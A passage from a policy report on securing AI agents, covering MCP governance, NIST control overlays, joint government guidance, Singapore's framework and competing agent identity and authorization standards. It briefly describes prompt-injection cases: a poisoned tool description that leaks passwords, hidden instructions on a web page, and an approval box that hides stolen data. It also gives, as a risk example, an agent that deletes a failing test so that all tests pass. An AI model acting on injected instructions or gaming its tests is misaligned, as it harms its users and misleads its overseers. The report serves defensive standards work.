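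Neither framework specifies who has to act. The bank could refuse unknown tools, Northfold could check every description for changes, and the operators of tool directories could remove malicious servers. OWASP recommends measures of all these kinds, but its entries for T16 and T17 do not assign them to anyone, which is normal for a risk list. The bank and Northfold therefore still have to divide the work in a contract.

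### MCP moves to the Linux Foundation

On 9 December 2025, Anthropic transferred MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. Block, a payments company, contributed goose, its software for building agents. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for instructions that coding agents read when they work on a project.

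The Agentic AI Foundation started with 49 members in three tiers. Eight members paid $350,000 each to be in the top tier: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Willison, 2025, *Agentic AI Foundation*). No major Chinese AI developer was among the 49. The foundation later announced 97 more members and made David Nalley chair of its governing board.

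The board decides on budgets, membership and new projects, while each project controls its own technical direction. MCP kept its existing maintainers and procedures, and the move did not change the protocol itself. By contrast, when SSL moved to the IETF, a working group with outside editors changed Netscape's design before publishing it as TLS. Companies could now build on MCP with less fear that Anthropic would change it to suit itself.

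Google had given A2A to the Linux Foundation as a separate project in June 2025, and it was not among the founding projects. It had backing from Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. By the end of the year, MCP and A2A, the two main agent protocols, had the same parent organization and several of the same corporate backers. Their technical leadership was separate, so if MCP's maintainers made logins compulsory, the rule would not apply to A2A.

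### Why shared ownership had not produced shared requirements

The foundation's announcement mentions MCP's "security controls" as one reason for its popularity, but sets no minimum that a server must meet. MCP's specification does tell developers to get users' consent before an agent calls a tool, and to distrust descriptions of a tool's behavior unless they come from a trusted server. It also states that the protocol cannot enforce these principles. Invariant Labs' experiment showed that consent can offer little protection, since the user had formally agreed.

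The foundation had no requirements of its own in December 2025, but three weeks was too short a time to write them, so their absence is weak evidence about whether shared ownership works. MCP's first year is better evidence. Anthropic could have made authorization compulsory in March or June, when it controlled MCP alone, but it did not, probably because a strict rule would have shut out servers that people were already using. The foundation's members have the same reason to avoid such a rule, which would now shut out even more servers.

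They also have a means of enforcement that the IETF lacked. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI make several of the most widely used MCP clients. If they jointly refused to connect to servers that don't require a login or whose descriptions change after approval, most server owners would have to comply, much as merchants had to follow PCI DSS once the card brands agreed on it. But the card brands were losing money to fraud, and it is less clear that AI companies lose much money when a customer's agent leaks a password.

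Until they agree on such a rule, Northfold can connect to all three customers' tools through one protocol but has to ask each customer what security it expects. The bank might insist on OAuth and fixed tool descriptions, while the machine builder accepts local tools with neither. One client can handle both, so Northfold has extra work but doesn't need to build a second product.

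## 2026: guidance from the United States, its allies and Singapore

In 2026 governments began advising customers like Northfold's on what security to expect from an agent. In January, NIST published its request for information and Singapore launched a governance framework for agents, and more documents followed during the year. All were voluntary, so none could force Northfold to build a second product. But it matters whether their advice agrees, because buyers copy official advice into contracts and legislators sometimes copy it into law.

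### The American initiative

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave the public until 9 March to comment on threats to agents and ways to secure them. It launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February, before the comments were due. NIST divides the initiative into three pillars:

1. helping industry develop standards for agents, and promoting US leadership in international standards bodies
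2. supporting open-source protocols for agents
3. research on the security and identity of agents.

CAISI mainly brings people together. It planned meetings, starting in April, about what keeps particular industries from adopting AI, and another part of NIST collected comments on a paper about agent identity. Companies and open-source projects write the protocols.

The announcement warns of a "fragmented ecosystem" and also aims at "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". In terms of the game between two standards bodies, the United States wants everyone to use the same text and wants that text to be its own. It can have both as long as other countries are willing to follow. For protocols they mostly are, because American companies created MCP and A2A and developers elsewhere gain by connecting to them.

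The aims of leading and reaching agreement conflict when another government also wants to lead. Talk of American dominance gives a Chinese ministry one more reason to value its own text. The United States would then have to choose between the two aims. It chose agreement in the 1990s, when it gave up the Orange Book for criteria with a largely European structure. In May 2026 two American agencies also co-signed guidance with four foreign agencies, but that was a small concession because guidance isn't binding. The two aims are probably compatible enough among allies, but probably not with China.

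### How an overlay adapts a control list

NIST's most detailed plan for agents starts from a control list that thousands of American security staff already know. That list, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), or SP 800-53, contains controls that organizations are supposed to customize. An overlay is a ready-made set of customizations for one technology or type of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that making an overlay involves picking controls from the list, modifying them for the risks at hand, adding guidance, and filling in values that the list leaves open, such as how often to scan for flaws.

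An annotated outline that NIST (2026) prepared for a workshop in January describes the method:

1. NIST matches the attacks in its own taxonomy to the SP 800-53 controls that would prevent or limit them.
2. It marks the controls that an organization should already have. It assumes that the organization follows NIST's baseline for systems where a breach would do moderate harm.
3. It tailors the selected controls to a particular use of AI.

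The outline's worked examples cover only predictive AI, such as software that screens resumes or forecasts when a machine will break down. One example covers AC-06, least privilege, which also matters a great deal for agents. The table compares the draft with the original control, as reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*.

| | AC-06 in SP 800-53 | AC-06 in the draft overlay |
|---|---|---|
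| **Requirement** | Give users, and processes acting for them, only the access they need for their tasks | Unchanged |
| **Who or what it covers** | Users and processes | Also names services, models, data pipelines and AI agents |
| **Added advice** | Create more roles and accounts where necessary | Consider a separate identity for each pipeline and service, and restrict service accounts to specific data, model files and computing resources |
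| **Changes over time** | No specific advice | Expect the access that people and programs need to change over the model's life |
| **Related attacks** | None listed | Two entries in NIST's attack taxonomy |

NIST's outline adds guidance to eleven controls in this way, without changing the requirements themselves. It also fills in a value for one of them, vulnerability scanning, which should take place when the system is deployed, after significant changes to the model and at intervals the organization chooses. If the American bank has already passed an audit against SP 800-53, it can therefore keep its old evidence and add to it. It would still have new work, because six of the eleven controls are outside the baseline that NIST assumes.

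Agents will be harder to fit into this scheme than predictive AI. A program that screens resumes needs the same few files every day, so the bank can list them in advance. Northfold's agent decides which files to open as it works through a bug. If the bank grants access to everything the agent might need, least privilege restricts very little, and if it grants much less, the agent will keep stopping to request access. The wording of AC-06 alone doesn't provide advice on this, so an agent overlay will have to give some.

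Overlays can work across borders where countries share a control list. Canada's government list has the same least-privilege control as NIST's, with the same number and nearly the same wording, according to myctrl.tools' *AC-6 Least Privilege*. A Canadian agency could therefore adopt NIST's overlay with little editing. A country whose list has a different structure would first need to map its controls to NIST's.

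An overlay resembles a Common Criteria protection profile, since both select from a shared catalog to suit one kind of product. The Common Criteria members found that a shared catalog didn't stop governments from writing separate profiles for the same product. Overlays for agents could also multiply, because any industry or government can write its own. But they would use the same control numbers, which would make their differences easy to find.

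### What NIST had published by December 2026

NIST first hoped to issue a public draft of one overlay early in its 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In the January outline, it moved the first drafts to the quarter ending in June 2026. On 2 December, the project's main page, now titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed only the outline and an August 2025 concept paper.

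| Planned document | Date in the January plan | Status on 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overview and method | Draft by June 2026 | Outline only |
| Predictive AI overlay | Draft by June 2026 | Outline with eleven worked controls |
| Generative AI overlay | Draft in 2026 or 2027 | No draft listed |
| Overlay for AI developers | Draft in 2026 or 2027 | No draft listed |
| Agent overlay, for single and multiple agents | Draft in 2026 or 2027 | No draft listed |

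The agent overlay comes last in the planned order. NIST intends to finish the whole series in 2027 if it has the resources, but the first drafts were five months late. The timing matters for convergence because other organizations are writing control lists for agents in the meantime. Companies may have built their audits around one of those lists by the time NIST publishes its own, and Farrell and Saloner found that users are slow to leave a standard they have invested in.

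NIST did better with documents that require less detail. It published its summary of the responses to the request for information, and a draft taxonomy of attacks in November.

### Joint guidance from six agencies

On 1 May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced the joint guidance that ASD's ACSC and its partners had written. The two American agencies among the authors were CISA itself and the NSA. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), Canada's edition of the text, sorts the risks into five categories. Northfold's coding agent could run into all of them:

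- **Privilege:** the bank gives the agent an administrator's account, and an attacker who tricks the agent gets the same access.
- **Design and configuration:** an engineer leaves a test tool connected after the agent goes into daily use.
- **Behavioural:** the agent deletes a failing test because its goal was to make all the tests pass.
- **Structural:** a testing company's agent returns a false result, and three other agents act on it.
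- **Accountability:** the bank can't work out from its logs which person or agent approved a change.

These categories divide the risks differently from OWASP's and MAESTRO's. OWASP's list of ten has a similar category for privilege, but it splits structural risks among supply chains, messages between agents and cascading failures. A table relating the lists would be fairly easy to draw up, though several entries would match more than one category.

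The agencies advise organizations to fit agents into their existing security model and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. CISA (2026) also lists layered defenses, strong identity management, threat modeling, continuous monitoring and regular security assessments. Much of this is ordinary security practice. The more distinctive advice is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data, and to consider alternatives first. The agencies suggest that an organization might reduce or drop a repetitive task that has little value instead of giving it to an agent.

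The bank would find this hard to reconcile with buying Northfold's product at all, since a bank's source code is sensitive. It is also in tension with NIST's initiative, which aims to see agents "widely adopted with confidence" and whose announcement describes agents that write code and manage email. One arm of the US government promotes adoption while two others urge caution. Both positions are reasonable given the agencies' jobs, but they leave buyers without a single American view to follow.

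The guidance carries no penalties. Organizations that follow it cannot be certified, because the advice is too general for an assessor to decide whether they comply. For instance, how much access counts as "broad" depends on the organization.

### How Singapore's advice differs

Singapore's telecoms and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on 22 January 2026. The framework is for organizations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Its four parts cover limiting risks before deployment, keeping humans accountable, applying technical controls, and helping end users act responsibly.

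| | Joint guidance | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Never give an agent broad or unrestricted access | Limit the agent's access to tools and data |
| **Testing and monitoring** | Model threats, monitor continuously and assess security regularly | Test before deployment and monitor afterwards |
| **Human control** | Set up robust oversight | Decide in advance which actions need a person's approval |
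| **Suitable tasks** | Low-risk and non-sensitive tasks only | Weigh the risks of each use, with no general limit to low-risk tasks |
| **End users** | Advice mainly for organizations | Tell users what the agent can do, and train them |
| **Legal force** | None | None |

The first three rows show broad agreement, and the others show no conflict. A company that limits its agent to low-risk tasks also satisfies Singapore's advice, which would let it consider a wider range of tasks. It can also train its users without going against any of the six agencies' recommendations. Northfold could build one agent for customers who follow either text.

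The difference over which tasks suit an agent affects whether customers buy one at all. A bank in Singapore could assess the risks, require approval before the agent changes anything important, and let it work on payment software. A bank in London that took the joint guidance literally would not let the agent work on that software at all. The guidance probably differs because security agencies answer for breaches, whereas IMDA also has an industry to promote.

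Agreement this general is weak evidence of convergence. Both texts recommend monitoring, but an assessor would need to know what the logs must contain, how long to keep them and who reviews them. The Common Criteria profile for operating systems also ran into trouble when it came to specifying such details. Singapore's device labels are a hopeful precedent, because other countries accepted them once all sides had a detailed standard to test against, but neither text on agents is based on such a standard.

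### A common vocabulary for attacks

On 9 November 2026 NIST published a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), which could make texts like these easier to compare. It classifies attacks on AI by criteria such as the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and describes ways to limit the damage. The draft updates an older series, and its stated purpose is to inform other standards by "establishing a common language". Maia Hamin and a NIST colleague wrote it with co-authors from Northeastern University, the company ElevenLabs and the UK's AI Security Institute. Comments are due by 18 December.

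The new edition concentrates on agents. According to NIST (2026), it has a separate index of attacks on agents, so other documents can refer precisely to a single attack. Auditors who use OWASP's list could count the malicious tool description that leaked the bank's passwords as one finding or two. If they also cited the same entry in NIST's index, Northfold's customers could see that it was a single flaw.

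The overlays already depend on such references. Each worked control in the January outline cites the attacks it addresses by their numbers in the 2025 edition of the taxonomy, so NIST will need to check those numbers against the new edition. Foreign control lists could cite the same numbers without adopting any American control. Something similar already works for software flaws, where Janovsky and colleagues were able to match a US government database of vulnerabilities against certificates from many countries.

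Two governments could cite the same taxonomy entry for data theft and still impose conflicting rules on session records, although the taxonomy would make the conflict easier to spot. It is useful only if others adopt it, and OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance already have their own categories, which their readers know. The taxonomy has a British co-author, which suggests some interest abroad but doesn't commit the UK government to its terms.

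### Why NIST now writes "super intelligence"

The draft taxonomy refers to "SI systems", where SI stands for super intelligence. *Super intelligence*, NIST's main page on the subject, attributes the term to Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which President Trump issued on 29 September 2026. The order directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in their own language. The change in terminology was therefore political, and NIST cites no technical reason for it.

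NIST applied the change quickly. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), an archived copy of the same page, shows the new title on 30 September. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On 20 October NIST renamed the overlay project and noted that it had not altered older documents, so the January outline still uses "AI", while the page that links to it uses "SI".

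Other agencies were less consistent in their terminology. In October the NSA, through its renamed Super Intelligence Security Center, joined CAISSI and CISA in recommending ten voluntary practices to organizations for responding to "super intelligence" incidents. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reported the same practices to security professionals under the older term, "AI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some federal agencies were still using "AI" in early December.

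The new name is mostly a nuisance for anyone mapping NIST's documents to foreign ones, because a mapping compares requirements, and least privilege is still AC-06 whatever the system is called. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. A mapping can therefore include a single note that NIST's "SI agent" means what Canada and Singapore call an AI agent.

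Some readers will still be misled. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses humans at nearly everything, so a German buyer might assume that guidance on SI systems does not cover a coding agent. The abbreviation also has an older meaning in SP 800-53, where SI is the code for the System and Information Integrity family of controls. An overlay could tell a bank to apply SI-10, which covers checking a system's inputs, to its SI system. Software that matches documents by their wording may confuse the two meanings, though a person can tell them apart.

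American delegates will also have to manage the difference in international bodies. ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026) reports that the State Department told diplomats in its international organizations bureau to use the new term in all communications. Their counterparts work with treaties, laws and standards that say "AI". Arguments over the word could take up meeting time, although translators routinely handle bigger differences.

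A new legal definition would cause more trouble than a new name. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until the end of November, to draft one. If lawmakers or agencies adopt a definition that covers only the most capable models, American rules might no longer apply to a simple agent that Canadian rules still cover. The two countries could then apply the same control, in nearly the same words, to different systems.

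## 2026: proposals for agent identity and authorization

However a country defines an agent, least privilege works only if a service can identify who is requesting access. When an agent contacts an airline's booking system, the airline needs to know which agent it is, whom it is acting for, what that person has allowed it to do, and how to cut it off if something goes wrong. Ordinary logins are little help because the airline can't distinguish an agent using a person's password from that person.

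*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) for the IETF, covers all four points. Its six authors work for Amazon Web Services, OpenAI, Okta and three security companies. They treat an agent as a workload, engineers' term for a running program that does a job on a server. Companies already have ways to identify workloads, so most of the draft explains how to combine those with OAuth.

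By September the IETF's workload identity group, WIMSE, had adopted the draft from Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on a text, not that the IETF has approved it.

### How two agents would book a trip

Suppose a Northfold engineer has to visit the machine builder in Germany and asks the company's booking agent to arrange a flight and a hotel. The booking agent hands the hotel to a second agent, which belongs to another company. Under the draft, it would work roughly like this:

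1. Northfold gives the booking agent an identifier, a name that no other program in its systems has.
2. Anyone could copy a name, so the agent also needs a credential, a signed file that ties the identifier to a secret key. Northfold's identity system checks the software and the server it runs on before issuing one. The credential soon expires, and the system renews it automatically.
3. The agent sends the engineer to Northfold's authorization server, which grants permissions. The engineer logs in and approves the request. The agent proves its own identity with its credential and receives an OAuth token that names both the agent and the engineer, the service it is for and the actions it permits.
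4. The hotel company has its own authorization server. The booking agent therefore exchanges its token at Northfold's server for a signed grant, and exchanges the grant at the hotel company's server for a new token. The new token has a narrower scope: it covers a hotel room for two nights, up to €300, and no flights.
5. Inside the hotel company, separate programs search for rooms and take payment. They use a transaction token, which is valid only for this booking. A thief who finds it in a log file can't use it to book a different room or change the price.
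6. The only free room costs €340, so the booking agent asks Northfold's server for a higher limit. The server refuses or sends the engineer a notification to approve or reject.
7. Both companies log which agent acted, for whom, what it asked to do, whether the server allowed it, and when. A shared reference number lets an auditor match the entries.
8. The customer cancels the meeting and the engineer withdraws permission. Northfold's server notifies the services that subscribe to such notices, and they must stop accepting the tokens without undue delay.

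None of this prevents prompt injection. A hotel's web page could still contain hidden instructions that cause the hotel agent to pick a bad room, but the agent could not spend more than €300 on it. The July draft of *AI-Auth* (Kasselman et al., 2026) also clarifies that the language model should not have access to the agent's credentials. The software around the model uses them instead, so an attacker can't get the model to reveal them.

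Step 6 addresses a weakness exploited in the attack on Cursor, where the agent's own approval box hid the stolen data. Under the draft, a click in the agent's own window does not count as authorization until the authorization server turns it into a grant. A notification outside that window is harder to manipulate, though it helps only if it shows the room and the price. Kasselman and colleagues also acknowledge that CIBA, the protocol they suggest for these notifications, doesn't fit mid-task approvals very well.

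Revocation is less certain than the steps suggest. Services don't have to subscribe to revocation notices, and a hotel company that doesn't subscribe will accept its token until it expires. Short token lifetimes limit this delay. According to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), Pamela Dingle remarked at a July meeting in Vienna that starting a session is easy and revoking it is hard, especially if the agent is no longer available. Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out that credentials expire, but an auditor may need to know much later who was responsible for the agent. A log that identifies the booking agent is of little use for this unless someone also recorded which department ran it.

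The biggest gap comes before step 3, when the engineer's instruction, which might only be "keep it cheap", has to be turned into a limit of €300. Kasselman and colleagues leave this conversion out of the draft, along with the rules for deciding which requests to allow and how to judge compliance. Two booking agents could follow the whole draft and still give the same request very different permissions.

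### Do agents need a new protocol?

Kasselman and colleagues argue that existing standards can meet most of agents' identity and authorization needs. They think developers who don't know those standards keep reinventing them, which wastes effort and risks incompatible products. MCP supports their case, because it has used OAuth for logins since March 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* describes six further refinements to MCP's use of OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth. Backers of a rival to OAuth would have to persuade the owners of thousands of MCP servers to switch.

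But ten of the existing specifications that the June draft relied on were unfinished IETF drafts, including those for the identifier, the credential, the exchange between companies and the transaction token. API Evangelist, a site that follows software interfaces, noted in 2026 that the WIMSE group's architecture had gone through eight revisions since April 2024 and that none of the group's documents had become a finished IETF specification. OAuth and basic token exchange are well established, but the parts that let agents at different companies work together are mostly new.

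Others doubt that OAuth is the right base. At IETF 126 in Vienna, Kathleen Moriarty wrote in the chat that OAuth had been found not to fit. The minutes don't include a reason. Moriarty mentioned two alternatives, one from Dick Hardt and one from Kasselman and a colleague. If the second was the agent authentication draft, it is an odd alternative to OAuth, since it uses OAuth throughout.

Hardt's own criticism carries more weight, because Hardt edited the OAuth 2.0 standard. At an OAuth group meeting on 1 June, Hardt said that OAuth lacks the right foundation for what agents need, though people should keep using it where it meets their needs (IETF, 2026). OAuth developed around applications that a developer registers with a service in advance and that ask for fairly predictable permissions. An agent may discover a hotel service during a task and need permissions nobody foresaw.

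Hardt's alternative is a protocol called AAuth. As described in Hardt (2026), in *AAuth Protocol*, agents sign their requests, and a service can choose among four arrangements:

- It can decide on the basis of the agent's identity alone.
- It can manage permissions itself.
- It can rely on the user's "person server", which confirms what the user has approved.
- It can have its own authorization server deal with the person server.

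AAuth is also meant to fill the gap that Kasselman and colleagues leave before step 3. *AAuth-Mission* (Hardt, 2026) borrows the military idea of a mission, in which a commander sets the objective and subordinates work out how to reach it. The engineer would approve the trip once, at the person server. According to McGuinness's *AAuth now has a mission layer*, requests can then carry a reference to the mission, and the person server keeps a log and handles requests for further permission. In Vienna, Ted Hardie warned against confusing a token that shows a request belongs to a mission with one that authorizes an action. The hotel still needs to know that the agent may spend €340, whatever the purpose of the trip.

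Hardt reported three deployments in June and four more on the way, far fewer than OAuth has. The name may also cause confusion. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, points out that Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White have a different proposal, also called AAuth, that extends OAuth. In White's earlier draft, *AAuth* (2025), the agent requests permission, waits for approval and then receives an ordinary OAuth token. A customer who asks Northfold for "AAuth support" could therefore mean a replacement for OAuth or an extension of it.

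OAuth may also adopt some of the technology of its rival, AAuth. Many OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone who steals them can use. Tying a token to a secret key prevents this, because the agent must also prove that it holds the key. OAuth already has one method for this, DPoP. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, reports that the OAuth group discussed a second in September, based on the same standard for signing web requests that AAuth and WIMSE use. If the group adopts this second method, one of the main technical differences between OAuth and AAuth will shrink.

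The large AI developers have mostly chosen to build on OAuth. In August, the Anthropic draft *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) adapted the agent authentication draft for platforms that host many agents. A service decides once to trust the platform instead of registering each agent. By its third version (Campbell, 2026), the draft also had an author from OpenAI. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, by engineers at the Chinese company Huawei, also builds on workload identity. These are only proposals, and the one from Anthropic and OpenAI leaves out access on behalf of a user, which is the hard part of the travel example. Still, competitors in the US and China are starting from the same base.

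There is no agreement yet on what an agent's identifier should identify. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the OAuth and WIMSE groups held a joint session in November on whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. If the hotel agent creates a subagent to compare prices, it is unclear how much the hotel's website needs to know about the subagent. The website may need only proof that the subagent is allowed to search.

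Flanagan also worries about privacy. A record that someone visited an airline's website reveals much less than an instruction to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets the traveler to a job interview without their employer finding out. Missions and detailed logs make agents easier to hold to account, but they also give more parties access to such information. Kasselman and colleagues require companies to keep a user's identity from unrelated services and recommend tokens that reveal as little as possible.

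### NIST, the OpenID Foundation and payments

NIST's concept paper of February 2026 proposed a project to show how organizations could apply existing identity standards to agents. In August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), on the agency's security blog, argued that agents need a strong identity foundation. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed there in October and used the same name for these systems as the draft by Kasselman and colleagues. The shared name is a better start than the two proposals called AAuth, though it doesn't commit NIST to the draft's requirements.

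The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, works on narrower problems. In March it answered NIST's request for information on agent security, drawing on a paper it had published the previous October (OpenID Foundation, *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security*, 2026). In June its AuthZEN group approved two working drafts (OpenID Foundation, 2026). One covers requests that a policy cannot allow yet because something is missing, such as the engineer's approval of the €340 room. The other covers permission to use particular MCP tools.

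The foundation also tests whether products work together, which the IETF generally leaves to others. Olivier, writing for the foundation, says the AuthZEN work fits with the IETF's transaction tokens and with Shared Signals, the foundation's system for revocation notices. *OIDF responds to EMVCo Agentic Payments framework draft*, on the foundation's website, includes a call for companies to show that MCP products from different vendors can secure agents together. Such demonstrations could expose differences that are not apparent from the written standards.

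Hardt's AAuth is now also an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, so that neutral body is both developing standards that build on OAuth and considering a replacement for it. OASIS was in a similar position with SAML and WS-Federation, which never merged.

Payments require stronger proof, because someone has to bear the loss if the engineer later denies approving the hotel. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is working on this problem. Its chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, writes in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that agents need a verifiable identity, limits set by the user, and a way to trace each action to a person who can withdraw permission. He mentions contributions from Google and Mastercard. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the buyer signs a "mandate" that states what the agent may buy. Mastercard's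 framework, Verifiable Intent, also aims to give merchants and banks proof of what the buyer wanted.

Google donated its protocol to FIDO in April, when FIDO announced two working groups on agents. Doolpa (2026), a technology news site, expected early drafts in late 2026 or early 2027, because FIDO's earlier login standard took about 18 months to reach that stage. *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* (McConvey, 2026) describes similar efforts by GLEIF, which runs a global system of company identifiers, and by the biometrics company iProov. EMVCo, which maintains the standard for chip cards, has drafted its own framework for agent payments.

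Several card brands take part in both FIDO and EMVCo, so the overlap between the two groups' work matters less than it seems. EMVCo's owners include Visa, Mastercard and China's UnionPay. If the owners agree on one form of proof, they can require it through their contracts with banks, as they did with PCI DSS.

| Part of the problem | What the proposals share | Where they compete |
|---|---|---|
| **Identity** | An identifier tied to a secret key | WIMSE credentials, AAuth's own agent tokens |
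| **Proof of who sent a request** | A signature made with the key | DPoP, WIMSE's proof tokens, signed web requests |
| **Permission** | OAuth tokens, except in Hardt's AAuth | Hardt's AAuth tokens |
| **Purpose of the task** | Very little | AAuth's missions; Kasselman and colleagues leave it to each system |
| **Human approval** | A check outside the agent's own window | Phone notifications, the OpenID draft, the person server, signed payment mandates |
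| **Revocation** | Tokens that expire | Shared Signals notices, ending a mission at the person server |

Most of this competition would only cause duplication. Northfold's agent could hold a WIMSE credential for one service and an AAuth token for another, much as browsers once supported both SSL and PCT. Problems arise when a job passes from one system to the other and the second service can't read the proof from the first.

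### Decentralized identity at the ITU

That problem would be greater with decentralized identity, which doesn't rely on authorization servers. An agent would have a decentralized identifier and prove control of it with a secret key. Anyone could look up the matching public key, sometimes on a distributed ledger, a record that many parties maintain. For permissions, the agent would use verifiable credentials, signed statements that the holder can show to anyone. Northfold could sign a credential for the booking agent, which would sign a narrower one for the hotel agent. A hotel could then check both signatures without contacting Northfold's server.

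The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has several projects in this area. ITU-T's *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026) lists them among the work that its security group had started by June:

| Project | What it would cover | Role of decentralized identity |
|---|---|---|
| **Ledger-based interoperability** | Security requirements for agents that use different identity systems | Essential, on a distributed ledger |
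| **Identity management framework** | Authentication, task-specific permissions and auditable workflows | Uses decentralized identifiers and verifiable credentials |
| **Accountability manifest** | A verifiable declaration of an agent's identity, intent and scope, including chains of delegation | Not specified |
| **Identity data model** | Common terms for an agent, its controllers, its model and its policies | Open to any technology |

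The first two projects would use decentralized identity directly, though only the first would depend on a ledger. The manifest addresses the same problem as Hardt's missions, and the data model could also be used with OAuth. These are project descriptions, so it is too early to say whether the finished texts will conflict with one another or with the IETF's work.

Another ITU project, on identity for telecom networks, assumes that existing identity systems are insufficient for autonomous agents, the opposite of what Kasselman and colleagues assume. The ITU has nevertheless proposed its own terminology and design guidelines as a first candidate for a common approach with the IETF. Supporters of decentralized identity are also in contact with the developers of MCP. In *Reflections on AGNTCon + MCPCon Europe 2026*, Caballero (2026) describes representing the Decentralized Identity Foundation's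 working group on trusted agents at an MCP conference in Amsterdam.

Decentralized identity suits companies that have no prior relationship, because a hotel can check a signature from a company it has never dealt with. But the hotel still has to decide whether to trust that company. Revocation also becomes harder if the hotel doesn't contact Northfold's server, since it then has to check a published list of withdrawn credentials. And if an agent uses the same public identifier everywhere, services can combine their records of what it did, which worries Flanagan.

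### Could a gateway preserve proof of delegation?

Suppose Northfold uses OAuth and the hotel company uses verifiable credentials. A gateway could connect them in much the same way as the US government's translator connected login protocols:

1. The gateway receives an OAuth token in which Northfold's server names the engineer, the booking agent and the €300 limit.
2. It checks Northfold's signature, then writes a verifiable credential with the same contents and signs it with its own key.
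3. The hotel agent shows the credential to a hotel, which checks the gateway's signature and accepts the booking.

The booking succeeds, but the hotel can no longer verify that Northfold authorized it. As with the login translator, the hotel has to trust the gateway.

The gateway could attach Northfold's original token as evidence, but some OAuth tokens are random strings that only the server that issued them can interpret. Others carry a signature that the hotel could check, but if they are bearer tokens, the hotel could also use them. Kasselman and colleagues advise against tools forwarding the tokens they receive for a similar reason. A token tied to the booking agent's key would be safer to share, but it would still prove only that Northfold had authorized the booking agent. To show that the booking agent had passed part of the job to the hotel agent, the gateway would need a second signed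 statement from the booking agent or from Northfold's server.

Signing each request doesn't solve this by itself. Kasselman and colleagues note that an encrypted connection often ends at a gateway, which breaks the proof of identity that comes with the connection. They recommend signing the messages as well, because a signature stays valid if the gateway passes the message on unchanged. But a gateway that translates a message has to rewrite it, so the original signature no longer matches. The hotel would need both the original and the translated message, and a way to compare them.

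Translating verifiable credentials into OAuth tokens also loses information. The gateway can check every signature in a chain of credentials and then issue a single OAuth token. OAuth's token exchange standard lets that token list earlier agents in the chain, but services must treat the list as information only and base their decisions on the current agent. Under the standard, a hotel couldn't refuse a booking because an earlier agent in the chain was unknown. Limits such as "two nights, up to €300" might also be lost, because OAuth services define their own permissions and may have no term for them. A common vocabulary such as the ITU's data model could help with this.

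Revocation requires the gateway to monitor both systems. If the engineer withdraws permission while the gateway is offline, the translated credential remains valid. The gateway can limit the damage by making the credential expire no later than the original token.

A gateway could therefore preserve proof of delegation only if every agent or server in the chain signed its own step and the gateway passed those signatures on intact. The agent authentication draft doesn't define a format for passing them between OAuth and verifiable credentials. For a €300 hotel room, the companies might agree by contract to trust the gateway. A bank facing a dispute over a much larger purchase would probably want the buyer's own signature, which signed payment mandates are meant to provide.

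## 2026: the division of work between the IETF, the ITU and open-source projects

A format for carrying signed proof of delegation between OAuth and verifiable credentials could come from the IETF, the ITU, or the open-source projects that maintain MCP and A2A. These bodies differ in who can take part and how they make decisions.

The IETF has no membership. Anyone can join its mailing lists and meetings, and participants officially speak for themselves, not their employers. People who want a new working group usually ask for a "birds of a feather" session, an open meeting to test whether enough participants agree on the problem. They also draft a charter, which sets out what the group will write and what it must leave to others. The steering group, whose members direct the IETF's technical areas, votes on the charter, and a single member can block it until someone resolves the objection.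 Once the working group exists, its chairs judge whether it has reached "rough consensus", which means it has answered the serious objections, even if some people still disagree.

The ITU is an organization of governments. Companies and universities can join its security group, Study Group 17, and write much of the text, but governments make the final decision on texts with regulatory implications. The study group first "determines" that such a text is ready, then the ITU consults its member states, and any national delegation at the final meeting can block approval. Routine technical texts go through a faster procedure. Anyone can attend the group's workshops, but its plenary meetings are restricted, though the ITU offers free passes to outside experts who ask the chair.

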